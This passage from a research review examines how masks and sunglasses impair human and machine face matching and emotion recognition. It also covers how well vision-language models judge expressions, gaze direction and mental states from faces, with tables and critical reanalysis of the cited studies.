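| Strangers, photographed the same day | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| Strangers, varied photographs | 1.16 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Celebrities, varied photographs | 2.74 | 1.80 | 1.75 |

Masks lowered every score, and it made no significant difference whether one face or both wore a mask. Carragher and Hancock had expected masks to impair matching less for familiar faces, but scores fell further for celebrities than for strangers. They think this is only because the scores for strangers had less room to fall. People still matched masked celebrities better than unmasked strangers.

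Masks also changed the kind of mistake people made. On the Glasgow test, masks made people more inclined to answer "different". With celebrities, people leaned towards "same", most strongly when only one face wore a mask. The test's design may explain this, because in pairs of lookalikes the less famous person always wore the mask. People who recognised the unmasked celebrity may have considered only whether the masked face could be the same person.

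### Do masks and sunglasses harm different judgements?

People rely mostly on the eyes to recognise someone and on the mouth to judge most emotions. If nothing else mattered, sunglasses would mainly impair judgements of identity, and masks would mainly impair judgements of emotion. Noyes and colleagues tested both kinds of judgement in the same people, using three equal groups of about 100: super-recognisers, people of typical ability who had often taken face tests, and people recruited from a general survey website.

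In the matching tasks, one photograph always showed a bare face, and the other showed a face that was bare or wore real sunglasses or a real mask. In the expression task, people saw one face for a second and chose from seven labels. The researchers added the sunglasses and masks to these faces digitally. The table shows average accuracy across the three groups.

| Task | Nothing covered | Sunglasses | Mask |
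|---|---|---|---|
| Matching celebrities | 93.7% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Matching strangers | 86.1% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Judging expressions | 80.5% | 76.3% | 61.5% |

Masks lowered scores more than sunglasses did in all three tasks, though the difference was not significant for celebrities, and super-recognisers matched strangers equally well with either. The gap was much wider for expressions, where masks lowered scores by 19 points and sunglasses by 4, than for matching strangers, where the drops were 7.5 and 5 points.

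These losses are hard to compare directly, because guessing is right 50 per cent of the time in a matching task but only about 14 per cent of the time with seven expression labels. Sunglasses removed about 13 per cent of people's advantage over guessing when they matched strangers' faces, and about 6 per cent when they judged expressions. Masks removed about 21 per cent and 29 per cent. By this measure, sunglasses impair identity matching more than expression recognition and masks do the reverse, but masks impair both more than sunglasses do.

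A mask hides much more of the face than sunglasses do, so that finding doesn't mean the mouth identifies people better than the eyes do. Matching strangers is also a different task from naming people one knows. When Royer and colleagues had people match strangers seen from different angles, good and poor matchers differed in their use of the nose and mouth.

The average for expressions also hides large differences between emotions. Masks cut the recognition of disgust from 89 to 33 per cent, while sunglasses hardly affected it. Recognition of sadness fell from 52 to 41 per cent with sunglasses but did not change significantly with masks. For fear, accuracy fell from 68 per cent to 54 with sunglasses and to 38 with masks, although Noyes and colleagues had predicted that sunglasses would be the bigger problem. People may have needed the mouth to tell fear from surprise. Which covering impairs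 recognition more therefore depends on the emotion at least as much as on whether people are judging identity or feeling.

The celebrity results are the least secure because each person saw only 12 pairs, two of each kind, and members of the two ordinary groups knew an average of about nine of the 12 celebrities.

### One mask or two?

Carragher and Hancock found no advantage when both faces in a pair wore masks, but a different group of people saw each kind of pair, so differences between the groups could have hidden a small effect. In *Two face masks are better than one*, Estudillo and Wong (2022) had the same 103 people match all three kinds of pair. They used 120 pairs of unfamiliar faces and again added the masks digitally.

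| Masks in the pair | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.64 |
| One | 81.6% | 84.3% | 2.04 |
| Two | 85.3% | 83.4% | 2.14 |

When two photographs showed the same person, people did better if both faces were masked than if only one was. Estudillo and Wong conclude that it helps when both photographs show the same parts of the face, even though a second mask hides more. Toseeb and colleagues found something similar in memory. People recognised faces well with or without hair, as long as the hair didn't change.

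The paper's title overstates this result, though. Participants were no better at recognising that two faces belonged to different people when both wore masks, and their overall ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs (d′) did not differ significantly. The masks instead changed how readily participants answered "same". One mask made them more cautious, and a second removed that caution, presumably because two masked faces look more alike whoever is wearing the masks.

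### Does knowing someone help?

Celebrities are an odd test of familiarity with masked faces, since hardly anyone has seen them masked in everyday life. Karmakar, Das and Das (2026), in *Visual exposure to masked faces benefits personally familiar but not famous face*, ran a better test on a university campus in India that was closed to the public during the pandemic. The participants had lived there for at least six months and regularly saw the other residents in masks.

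Participants saw faces one at a time, each for a tenth of a second, and clicked whenever the person was the same as two faces earlier. The two photographs were always different, and either both faces wore digital masks or neither did. The table gives results for the 36 people included in the analysis. "Repeats spotted" is the share of repeats they clicked on, and "false alarms" is the share of other faces they clicked on.

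| Faces | Repeats spotted, bare → masked | False alarms, bare → masked | d′, bare → masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow residents | 81.2% → 73.6% | 1.0% → 2.9% | 3.76 → 2.75 |
| Celebrities | 72.3% → 62.3% | 0.6% → 1.9% | 3.36 → 2.62 |
| Strangers | 68.2% → 66.5% | 5.5% → 7.3% | 2.16 → 1.88 |

The paper reports the drop in repeats spotted as 15.95 per cent for celebrities and 10.27 per cent for fellow residents, figures calculated by dividing each drop by the masked score. The drops were 9.9 and 7.6 percentage points.

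Karmakar and colleagues conclude that seeing particular people in masks makes them easier to recognise in masks. Reaction times give this some support, because masks significantly slowed recognition of celebrities but not of fellow residents. The accuracy results support it much less. People spotted fewer repeated faces when the faces were masked, but the drop did not differ significantly between the types of face. Masks harmed recognition of fellow residents more than recognition of celebrities when measured by d′, which also accounts for false alarms.

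More surprisingly, masks made no significant difference to how many repeated strangers people spotted. People spotted 68 per cent of these repeats while clicking on only 5.5 per cent of the other unknown faces, which is far better than guessing. Karmakar and colleagues' explanation, that unknown faces are so hard to remember that masks can't make the task much worse, is therefore unconvincing. People did only slightly better with unmasked celebrities, yet masks lowered that score by ten points.

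Kollenda and de Haas (2022), in *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing*, also found that masks impair memory for faces, though from a much lower baseline. They showed 64 people in Germany 100 faces, half of them masked, then gave them a surprise memory test using different photographs without masks. Masks in the first set of photographs lowered d′ from 0.44 to 0.21 for people the participants were unlikely to know, and by about the same amount, from 1.02 to 0.75, for well-known people.

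So a low baseline probably isn't the main reason for the Indian result. Part of the reason is that masks raised false alarms and slowed correct responses with strangers, and counting only the repeats people spotted leaves out both effects. The photographs of strangers also came from a research database and those of celebrities from the internet, so two pictures of the same stranger may have looked more alike above the mask than two of the same celebrity. With a sample of 36 people, a modest loss could also easily go undetected.

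### Real masks and digital ones

Most of these experiments used digital masks, which fit every face neatly. *Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether digital masks are a fair substitute for real ones.

The first experiment examined why masks make faces harder to match. Seventy-nine people matched strangers' faces when one face was bare, wore a closely fitted patch, wore a loose square patch or had its lower half cropped away. Accuracy was 69 per cent with nothing covered and 60 to 62 per cent in the other three conditions. The shape of the covering made no difference, so people were probably not using the outline of the jaw under the mask. Cropping the lower half reduced accuracy as much as covering it, so the mask's main effect can't be to distract people. The remaining explanations are that masks hide useful features or disrupt holistic processing,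 and this experiment could not distinguish between them.

To compare digital masks with real ones, the researchers used photographs that 60 volunteers sent in of themselves with and without their own masks. They tested 175 people of typical ability and 136 super-recognisers. Overall accuracy was 89 per cent with bare faces, 83 per cent with digital masks and 81 per cent with real ones. Super-recognisers did better throughout, but masks reduced their accuracy about as much as everyone else's.

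Four face recognition networks also did worse with real masks than with digital ones. Two were research systems that made no mistakes with bare faces, and the other two were FaceNet and ArcFace, older designs that the researchers included to show progress.

The real masks hid more of the face than the digital ones (48 per cent on average, against 39), but the size of a mask did not predict how often people were wrong. Ritchie and colleagues suspect that the varied fabrics and fits of real masks add confusing detail. Another possible explanation is that the digital masks were added to the bare-faced photographs, while the real masks were worn in different photographs, perhaps with a different angle or light. Under either explanation, tests with digital masks may underestimate the difficulty of a real check.

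### How a mask shifts the similarity score

Operators usually choose a recognition system's similarity threshold from tests with bare faces. If a face is masked in one of the photographs being compared, the scores shift but the threshold stays the same.

Carragher and Hancock gave their two tests to a research network that had not been trained on masked faces. It scores pairs from −100 to 100 and declares a match above 40. On the Glasgow test, masking one face in each pair cut the average score for same-person pairs from 83 to 53, still well above 40, and the network made only one mistake. On the harder test, the average for same-person pairs of unfamiliar faces fell from 74 to 41, and the network began to reject many true matches. The two falls were about the same size, so a system that passes an easy test with masks may do so only because its scores started further above the threshold.

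If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, we can estimate error rates from the averages and standard deviations (SD) for strangers in the harder test. With one mask, same-person pairs averaged 41.35 with an SD of 8.11. The threshold of 40 is 0.17 SDs below that average, so the system would reject about 43 per cent of true matches.

| Strangers, varied photographs | No masks | One mask | Two masks |
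|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, average score (SD) | 73.8 (6.9) | 41.4 (8.1) | 59.8 (10.7) |
| Different people, average score (SD) | 21.2 (8.7) | 12.7 (8.5) | 19.8 (13.7) |
| Estimated true matches rejected | Under 0.1% | 43% | 3% |
| Estimated false matches accepted | 1.6% | 0.1% | 7% |

The same threshold is thus much stricter than the operator intended when one of the two faces being compared is masked. When both are masked, it lets through over four times as many false matches as it does with bare faces, because the scores for pairs of different people vary more.

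The operator could keep false matches at about 1.6 per cent by lowering the threshold to 31 for one mask and raising it to 49 for two. The system would then reject about 10 per cent of true matches with one mask and 16 per cent with two. Changing the threshold restores the intended balance between the two kinds of error, but it can't recover the information that the mask hides.

These are rough estimates from 20 pairs of each kind. The pairs showing different people were chosen to look alike, so false matches would be rarer among random strangers. Other systems may react differently. Of three commercial systems that Carragher and Hancock tested, one did about as well as the research network, another often failed to detect masked faces, and the third treated masks as a similarity between faces and accepted many false matches.

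When one photograph showed a person in a real mask, Ritchie and colleagues added a digital mask to the unmasked face in the reference photograph. This improved the two research networks. The older networks got only slightly better at telling people apart. They mostly became more likely to classify two photographs as a match, much as a second mask had made people more likely to answer "same".

### How much does training on masks help?

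The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition software. In July 2020 it published results for 89 commercial algorithms developed before the pandemic. Even the best of them had error rates between 5 and 50 per cent when they compared photographs with digitally added masks to unmasked photographs of the same people.

Later that year NIST reported on 65 algorithms that developers had submitted after mid-March 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, the median rate of rejected true matches was about 25 per cent lower than before, though some of the new algorithms still failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked faces. When the stored photographs also showed masks, systems rejected fewer true matches but accepted more false ones, as in the worked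 example. These figures are six years old and are best read as a starting point. The evaluation was still ongoing in December 2023, according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, which makes face recognition software.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures, corrected in January 2026, in *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*. They compared networks on 100,000 pairs of bare faces and 100,000 pairs of masked ones. For each test, they set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would be accepted as a match.

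| Network | Masks in training? | Bare faces | Masked faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (R100) | No | 99.11% | 80.93% |
| Large (R100), best masked version | Yes | 99.06% | 90.07% |
| Medium (R50) | No | 96.93% | 65.12% |
| Medium (R50), best masked version | Yes | 98.22% | 85.00% |
| Small transformer (ViT-Tiny) | Yes | 99.02% | 89.43% |

Including masked faces as 15 per cent of the training photographs roughly halved the large network's errors on masked faces, with almost no increase in errors on bare ones. It still made about ten times as many errors with masks as without, even though Zhang and colleagues had already adjusted the threshold for masked faces. They do not specify whether one or both faces in each masked pair wore a mask, which matters because the two situations shift scores differently.

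Searching a database for one person is harder than comparing two photographs, because each extra face could be a close lookalike. When the best masked version of the large network searched 10,000 faces for a masked person, its top answer was right 89.6 per cent of the time. With 100,000 faces, that fell to 80.2 per cent. For bare faces, the figures were 98.2 and 96.1 per cent.

Another approach is to ignore the mask. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adds a small mask detector to existing face recognition networks. If the detector finds a mask, the system picks the 100 most similar people in the usual way, then reorders them by comparing only the upper half of the face. With FaceNet, the top match was correct for 95.6 per cent of bare faces and 59.5 per cent of masked ones. Comparing upper halves raised the masked figure to 70.2 per cent, recovering a little under a third of the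 loss.

People in Ritchie and colleagues' experiment did no better when the lower half of the picture was removed altogether, but FaceNet improved. This suggests that networks, unlike people, lose some accuracy because of the mask itself, not only because of what it hides. But FaceNet is an old network, and all the masks were digital.

### Does the eye region work better on its own?

A network trained only on the eye region might be the best choice when a mask hides the lower face. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (November 2026) tested this idea by adapting a general-purpose vision network to faces. One version used the whole face, and another used only the eyes, eyebrows and top of the nose. Two more combined both views, one weighting them equally and the other learning how much weight to give each.

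The study measured performance in two ways. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts when its threshold keeps false accepts at or below a set rate.

| Version | AUC, masks | True matches accepted, masks (1% false accepts) | AUC, sunglasses |
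|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.885 | 25.5% | 0.891 |
| Eye region | 0.922 | 8.5% | 0.791 |
| Both, equal weight | 0.913 | 29.1% | 0.895 |
| Both, learned weight | 0.899 | 31.9% | 0.892 |

With masks, the eye-region version had the best AUC but accepted by far the fewest true matches at the strict threshold. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose system A scores one in ten different-person pairs above all the same-person pairs, and the rest below them. Its AUC is 0.9, but it can't accept any true matches without also accepting false ones. System B scores half of the same-person pairs above all the different-person pairs, and the other half above only 60 per cent of them. Its AUC is only 0.8, but it is the system an identity check needs, because it can accept half of all true matches with no false ones.

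The eye-region version's good AUC may not be reliable either. The masked test included only nine people, with 47 same-person pairs and 376 different-person pairs. The whole-face version had the better AUC (0.936 against 0.907) on a separate collection of masked faces with 802 pairs. All the versions were trained on photographs of just 128 people and were weak by current standards. An ordinary face recognition network from 2021, given carefully aligned photographs, reached 0.940 with masks and 0.944 with sunglasses. The clearest and least surprising result is that a system that uses only the eye region does badly when someone puts on sunglasses.

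The study also tested how well a threshold works on new photographs. For the version with learned weights, the author chose a threshold that gave at most 1 per cent false accepts on one set of masked faces. The rate was about 2 per cent on the nine test identities and 32 per cent on a large collection from another source. Nobody has verified the names in that collection, so some of the "false" accepts may be labelling errors, but a false-accept rate that high would make a system useless.

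### What this means for identity checks

At a staffed check, the simplest solution is to ask people to lower their masks briefly. Suppose 10,000 masked travellers pass through a gate that uses Zhang and colleagues' large network, and that the network's accuracy is the share of true matches it accepts. The gate would reject about 1,900 of them if the network had not been trained on masked faces and about 1,000 if it had, compared with about 90 if they all showed their faces. Sending the rejected travellers to an officer who also compares masked faces would not help much, because the ordinary participants in Noyes and colleagues' experiment were wrong about roughly one in four masked strangers.

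People in old security footage have to be identified with their masks on. A witness or investigator comparing a masked stranger with a photograph may be too ready to say they are different people, while someone who thinks they recognise a masked acquaintance may be too ready to say it is the same person. Carragher and Hancock's celebrity test was designed partly to produce the second mistake, but Noyes and colleagues also found that masks on celebrities mainly caused errors when the two people were different. A confident identification of a masked acquaintance therefore needs other evidence to support it.

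Where masks must stay on, as in some hospitals, operators need to set the threshold using the kinds of masks and photographs the system will be used on. Bare-faced reference photographs are safer, since masked ones can raise false accepts. Buyers should also ask for both error rates at the threshold in use and the number of different people in the test. If a system makes no false accepts in 376 independent comparisons, its true false-accept rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false accepts.

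## How do AI models judge emotion, gaze and mental state from faces?

AI models can label clear expressions fairly well, and GPT-4o picks the expected word for the mental state shown by a pair of eyes more often than the average person does. Models are much worse at telling where someone is looking, especially when the eyes and head point in different directions.

Researchers have tested two kinds of model. An expression network learns from photographs that people have labelled "happy", "sad" and so on, and it can only choose from those labels. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It cuts a picture into patches, turns the patches into numbers and processes them together with the words of the question. Researchers can ask the same model what someone feels, which object they are looking at or what they may do next, without training it on any of these tasks. Its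 answer may depend on how the question is worded.

### Covering the mouth of a happy face

An expression network gives each label a score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^s / (the sum of e^s over all the labels)

Suppose a model gives a face scores of 2 for happy, 1 for neutral and 0 for sad, which correspond to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If covering the mouth lowers the happy score to 0 and does not change the others, the probability of "happy" falls to 21 per cent and that of "neutral" rises to 58 per cent, so the model's answer changes from "happy" to "neutral". As with recognition networks, researchers can move a patch around the face to map how much each part contributes.

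In *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus*, Méndez, Celeghin and colleagues (2022) used this method on a small network modelled on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes. They trained the network to sort about 20,700 photographs from the web into happy, sad and neutral faces. It classified 71 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

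One study covered parts of each face with a grey patch to test how a neural network recognizes emotion, then repeated the test with Bubbles, a method that reveals random parts of the face instead. The two methods gave similar results. Covering the mouth of a happy face greatly reduced the network's accuracy, while covering anything else made little difference. The eyes and eyebrows were most useful for recognizing sad faces, and both the eyes and the mouth mattered for neutral ones.

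People also recognise happiness mainly by the mouth, but this similarity is weak evidence that the network judges emotion as people do. With only three labels, a smile is enough to separate happiness from both alternatives, so almost any successful system would use the mouth. The network also relied on coarse detail, correctly classifying 68 per cent of blurred faces but only 35 per cent of faces reduced to fine detail. A smile is easier to detect in a blurred face than a change in the eyelids is. Méndez and colleagues built the network to study the brain rather than to be the most accurate expression recogniser of its time.

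Also in 2022, researchers in China compared how seven networks and 30 people judged whether a face looked East Asian or white. They covered parts of the faces for the networks but not for the people, which limits the comparison. Covering the nose distorted the answers of all seven networks, covering both eyes disrupted most of them, and covering the mouth affected only one much. The mouth therefore mattered least for judging ethnicity, although it mattered most for judging happiness, so the useful parts of a face depend on the task for networks as well as for people. The networks were all ordinary image classifiers, and the oldest dated from 2012.

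### Teeth and smiles

Vision-language models also seem to depend on the mouth, although the evidence is less direct. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 photographs from the web, 500 each for six emotions and a neutral expression. They then gave the photographs to ten vision-language models and one expression network.

Nearly all the models did worse when the teeth were hidden. The best, an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4o but lists in an appendix as the smaller GPT-4o-mini, fell from 56 to 45 per cent. The expression network fell from 46 to 39 per cent. These scores are averages across the emotions, so they don't drop merely because fewer happy faces were left in the second group. (Of the 500 happy faces, 378 showed teeth, compared with 112 of the neutral ones.)

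However, the faces with and without visible teeth belonged to different people in different photographs. People who show their teeth may be making stronger expressions, which are easier to recognise from any part of the face. Isolating the effect of the teeth would have required covering or editing the mouth in the same photographs.

When the OpenAI model reported teeth that weren't there, it labelled most of those faces happy, including every surprised face in that group. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model takes a shortcut, inferring a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile. The order could also be the reverse, since the model may first classify a face as happy and then report teeth because they usually go with happiness.

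Tsangko and colleagues also asked this model to describe each face and rate how positive its emotion was. Raised eyebrows were more strongly associated with positive ratings than visible teeth were, and the features the model reported together accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in its ratings. The model's answers were therefore consistent with one another, but this doesn't show which parts of the picture produced them. The prompt may also have influenced the result, because it included a sample answer describing a happy face with raised eyebrows, visible teeth and a highly positive rating.

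*Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) examined which parts of a picture received the most weight in the middle and later layers of a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B. When the model judged emotion, most of the weight went to the face, particularly the mouth. Covering the face didn't increase the weight on the rest of the body, although a slumped or tense body can also show emotion. These weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, because a model can give weight to a feature without using it, just as a person can look at a feature without using it.

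### Separating the eyes from the head

In most photographs, people roughly face what they are looking at, so a model can often judge gaze correctly from the direction of the head, ignoring the eyes. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took photographs in which this shortcut fails.

Their main set has 1,360 photographs of one man at a table with two, three or four objects on it. He is always looking at one of the objects, and the model has to choose which from a list. The researchers varied the camera angle and how far apart the objects were. They also took the photographs under three conditions:

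- he turned his head however he liked
- he pointed his head and eyes at the same object
- he kept his head still, pointing at one object, and moved only his eyes to each of the others

Suppose three photographs show a man at a table with tulips, a cup and a kettle. His head points at the tulips in all three, and only his eyes change, looking at the tulips in the first, the cup in the second and the kettle in the third. Asked what he is looking at, a model that uses the eyes should give three different answers, while one that uses only the head will answer "tulips" each time and be right once.

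The table shows accuracy when the man turned his head as he liked. Gaze-LLE is a specialised model trained to find what people are looking at.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the people's scores come from a pilot study that used a different set of 900 photographs, of two women. Zhang and colleagues consider the two sets roughly equally hard, and GPT-4o's scores of 58, 43 and 33 per cent on the pilot photographs support this. The gap between people and models is far too large for a small difference in difficulty to explain. In an even earlier test, 94 of 111 vision-language models did not do significantly better than guessing.

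GPT-5.2 was right 45 per cent of the time when the man's head and eyes pointed at the same object, but only 28 per cent when they pointed at different ones. Some sets of photographs differed only in the eyes, and GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to every photograph in 58 per cent of these sets. Guessing would do so in about 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 effectively ignored the eyes, which may be slightly too strong, because its answers did shift a little with the eyes when the objects were far apart.

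People also misjudge gaze somewhat when the head is turned, but a system that judged gaze only from head direction would be wrong by the full angle between the head and the eyes.

The paper's title describes only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2 failed on more than half of the photographs even when the head and eyes pointed the same way. The direction of the head was enough to give the right answer in those photographs, so the model must also have had trouble judging that direction or following it to an object on the table.

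Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. People had seen pictures of the same size, 448 by 448 pixels, and larger pictures did not help GPT-5.2. Listing the objects from left to right improved its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, so it wasn't just failing to find them. Telling it to locate the eyes and trace the line of sight made no significant difference. But the researchers told the models in every prompt that they should answer with a letter and didn't need to write out their reasoning. GPT-5.2 gave only a letter, so its scores may understate what it can do when it works through the problem first.

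### Is the training data to blame?

Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is that models learn from internet pictures, which rarely show the eyes in detail and in which people usually face what they are looking at. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE further on 70 per cent of their own photographs. On photographs they had held back, its accuracy rose from 16 to 34 per cent when the man's eyes and head pointed in different directions, and from 65 to 77 per cent when he turned his head freely.

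So training on the right examples can reduce the reliance on the head without changing the model's design. But the held-back photographs showed the same three people and rooms as the training photographs, so the model may partly have learned details specific to those scenes. It still did far worse when the eyes and head pointed in different directions than when they pointed the same way (70 per cent). Gaze-LLE is also not a vision-language model, and such models might gain more or less from the same training.

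Before this extra training, Gaze-LLE had performed as well as people on a standard set of everyday photographs, so a good score on such a set doesn't show that a model can use the eyes.

### Newer models and everyday photographs

*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, on everyday scenes. Both companies have since released newer models. In separate tasks, the models had to mark the point a person was looking at, and decide whether one person was looking at another, whether two people were looking at each other, and whether two people were attending to the same thing.

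Wang and colleagues scored these yes-or-no judgements with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R), the share of true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Half of the true answers were "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The first column of the table shows the average angle, measured in the picture, between the direction the model gave and the true one.

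| Model | Error in direction | One looking at the other | Looking at each other | Attending to the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised gaze model | 11.0° | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on gaze | 14.2° | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Always "yes" | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

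On a larger set of the same kind of photographs, a person's answers differed from other people's by 11 degrees on average, the same as the specialised model's error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was only slightly larger. Both new models were good at telling whether two people were looking at each other. When judging whether two people were attending to the same thing, they scored only slightly higher than a model would by always answering "yes".

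Wang and colleagues found that reasoning step by step helped Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to locate gaze. With a plain question, its average error was 48.5 degrees. The error fell to 30.7 degrees when they asked it to consider the scene, the person's activity, the head and eyes, and the possible targets, and gave it two worked examples. The same help did not improve its judgements about pairs of people. The gaze result is another reason to suspect that GPT-5.2 would have done better in Zhang and colleagues' test if it had reasoned first.

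These results don't show whether the newer models have learned to use the eyes. In an everyday photograph, a woman bent over a laptop is probably looking at the screen, and a model can work that out with her eyes covered. Wang and colleagues found that models did best when the target was prominent and fitted what the person was doing. In harder scenes, the models' answers were scattered among several targets, some of them implausible given the direction of the head. When the researchers removed the pictures and left only the positions of the heads, performance on the questions about pairs of people fell almost to chance. The models were therefore using the pictures, but they could have relied more on heads, bodies and objects than on eyes. Testing the newer models on Zhang and colleagues' photographs, and letting them reason, would help settle the question.

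### GPT-4o and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Models have done much better on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which test-takers choose one of four words for a photograph of someone's eyes. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both the original test and the newer multiracial version. The model did better than people on upright eyes but worse on upside-down ones.

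GPT-4o also tended to make the same mistakes each time it took the test. Its pattern of errors was similar to people's when the eyes were upright, but qualitatively different when they were upside down. People seem to use much the same information to identify upright and inverted faces. GPT-4o seems to have processed the inverted pictures differently, although its errors alone can't show how.

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) gives exact scores for upright eyes. Its summary refers to multimodal models in general, but the researchers tested only GPT-4o. They ran it 100 times on each version and compared its scores with existing results from thousands of people.

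| Version | People | GPT-4o | People's errors | GPT-4o's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 90% | 29% | 10% |
| Multiracial | 62% | 83% | 38% | 17% |

On the original test, the average person was wrong nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. In half of the runs, Akben and colleagues first showed GPT-4o ten photographs from the test with the correct answers, but this did not raise its scores significantly.

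The researchers then formed groups of 5 to 90 people and took each group's most popular answer to every question. They did the same with separate runs of GPT-4o. The groups of people beat the groups of GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups with about ten people for every GPT-4o run did better than both.

Pooling GPT-4o's answers helps so little because its errors are consistent. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answers to four of the 36 questions and gets the rest right. It will score 89 per cent on a single attempt, and pooling its answers from 50 attempts will not change that. But if 55 per cent of people choose the right word for a photograph and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the most common answer in a large group will almost always be correct.

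The original test also favours groups because its creators kept only photographs on which people tended to agree. A large group should therefore get nearly everything right, even if no one in it knows what the person in the photograph was thinking. For the same reason, GPT-4o's high score means it chose the popular word more often than a typical person did.

### Had GPT-4o already seen the answers?

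The original test is so widely used that its photographs and answers may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. If so, the model could have recalled some answers instead of working them out from the eyes.

The multiracial version is a partial check on whether GPT-4o relied on memory, since it came out only in 2024 and uses different photographs. GPT-4o scored 19 percentage points higher than people on the original and 21 points higher on the new version, so its advantage does not depend on the old photographs. Its score fell by 7 points on the new version, while people's fell by 9. Its advantage shrank somewhat when measured by errors, because it made about a third as many as people on the original and nearly half as many on the new version. Memory could therefore have added a little to its score on the original, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

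The results with upside-down pictures suggest that GPT-4o had not simply memorised which word in each list was correct, because turning the picture over should then have made no difference. But it could still have remembered the photographs and failed to recognise them upside down. Stronger tests would use new, unpublished photographs, or give the model the four words without a picture to see how often it can choose correctly from the words alone. Wang and colleagues ran this second kind of test for gaze.

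### Good with words, poor with gaze

GPT-4o chose the expected mental-state word 90 per cent of the time, yet it could barely tell which of four objects a man was looking at. These results seem to conflict, because a person who could judge someone's mental state from their eyes would surely be able to tell where that person was looking.

Most of the conflict disappears if the Eyes Test measures agreement about words more than insight into minds. Vision-language models learn from enormous numbers of pictures with text, in which people often describe how someone looks. This prepares them well to choose between "playful" and "despondent". A rough impression of the brows and eyelids may rule out two or three of the words. In the gaze test, the words "cup" and "kettle" don't make either answer more likely, so the model has to work out the angle of the gaze.

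This would also explain why models locate gaze better in everyday photographs, where they can make up for reading the eyes poorly by using knowledge of what people usually do with laptops, balls and one another. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenes so that this knowledge wouldn't help.

The pictures also differ. The eyes fill the frame in the Eyes Test but take up only a tiny part of the gaze photographs. Enlarging the whole gaze photograph did not help GPT-5.2, but that kept the rest of the scene in the picture, which cropping to the eyes would remove. If a model could tell left from right in a close-up of the eyes but not in the whole scene, its difficulty would lie in finding the eyes or combining them with the head, rather than in reading them.

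### Intentions in whole scenes

Few tests directly measure how well vision-language models judge what someone intends, and those that do usually use images of much more than a face. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, showed four models 30 photographs of scenes such as people praying, comforting someone or bullying. The models had to describe each person's intention or state of mind in their own words, name the visual clues and predict what might happen next.

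Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers with their own descriptions, giving one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. For intentions, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 30 and GPT-4o-mini scored 27.5, while two small open models scored 17 and 7.5. All four models are now old. The researchers left out any photograph whose meaning was unclear, and they don't report how well other people would have done.

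None of the models recognised that someone meant to cheat in an exam. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". Cheating may be hard to spot because the clue can be a sideways glance, which the models that followed head direction missed in the gaze study. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on one photograph. The models also sometimes named the right intention for the wrong reason, so a correct answer does not show that they had used the person's face.

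Using such cues while interacting with someone is even harder. In Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf's *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), two copies of a model controlled characters in a virtual room with two boxes. One character knew which box held a reward and had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the 11 vision-language models tested could not make the first character's gaze and movement point consistently towards either box. Even when the signals were clear, the second character usually failed to act on them.

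A different system, which had a separate component to track each character's beliefs, succeeded in every condition, so the task was possible. Yan and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models might do much better.
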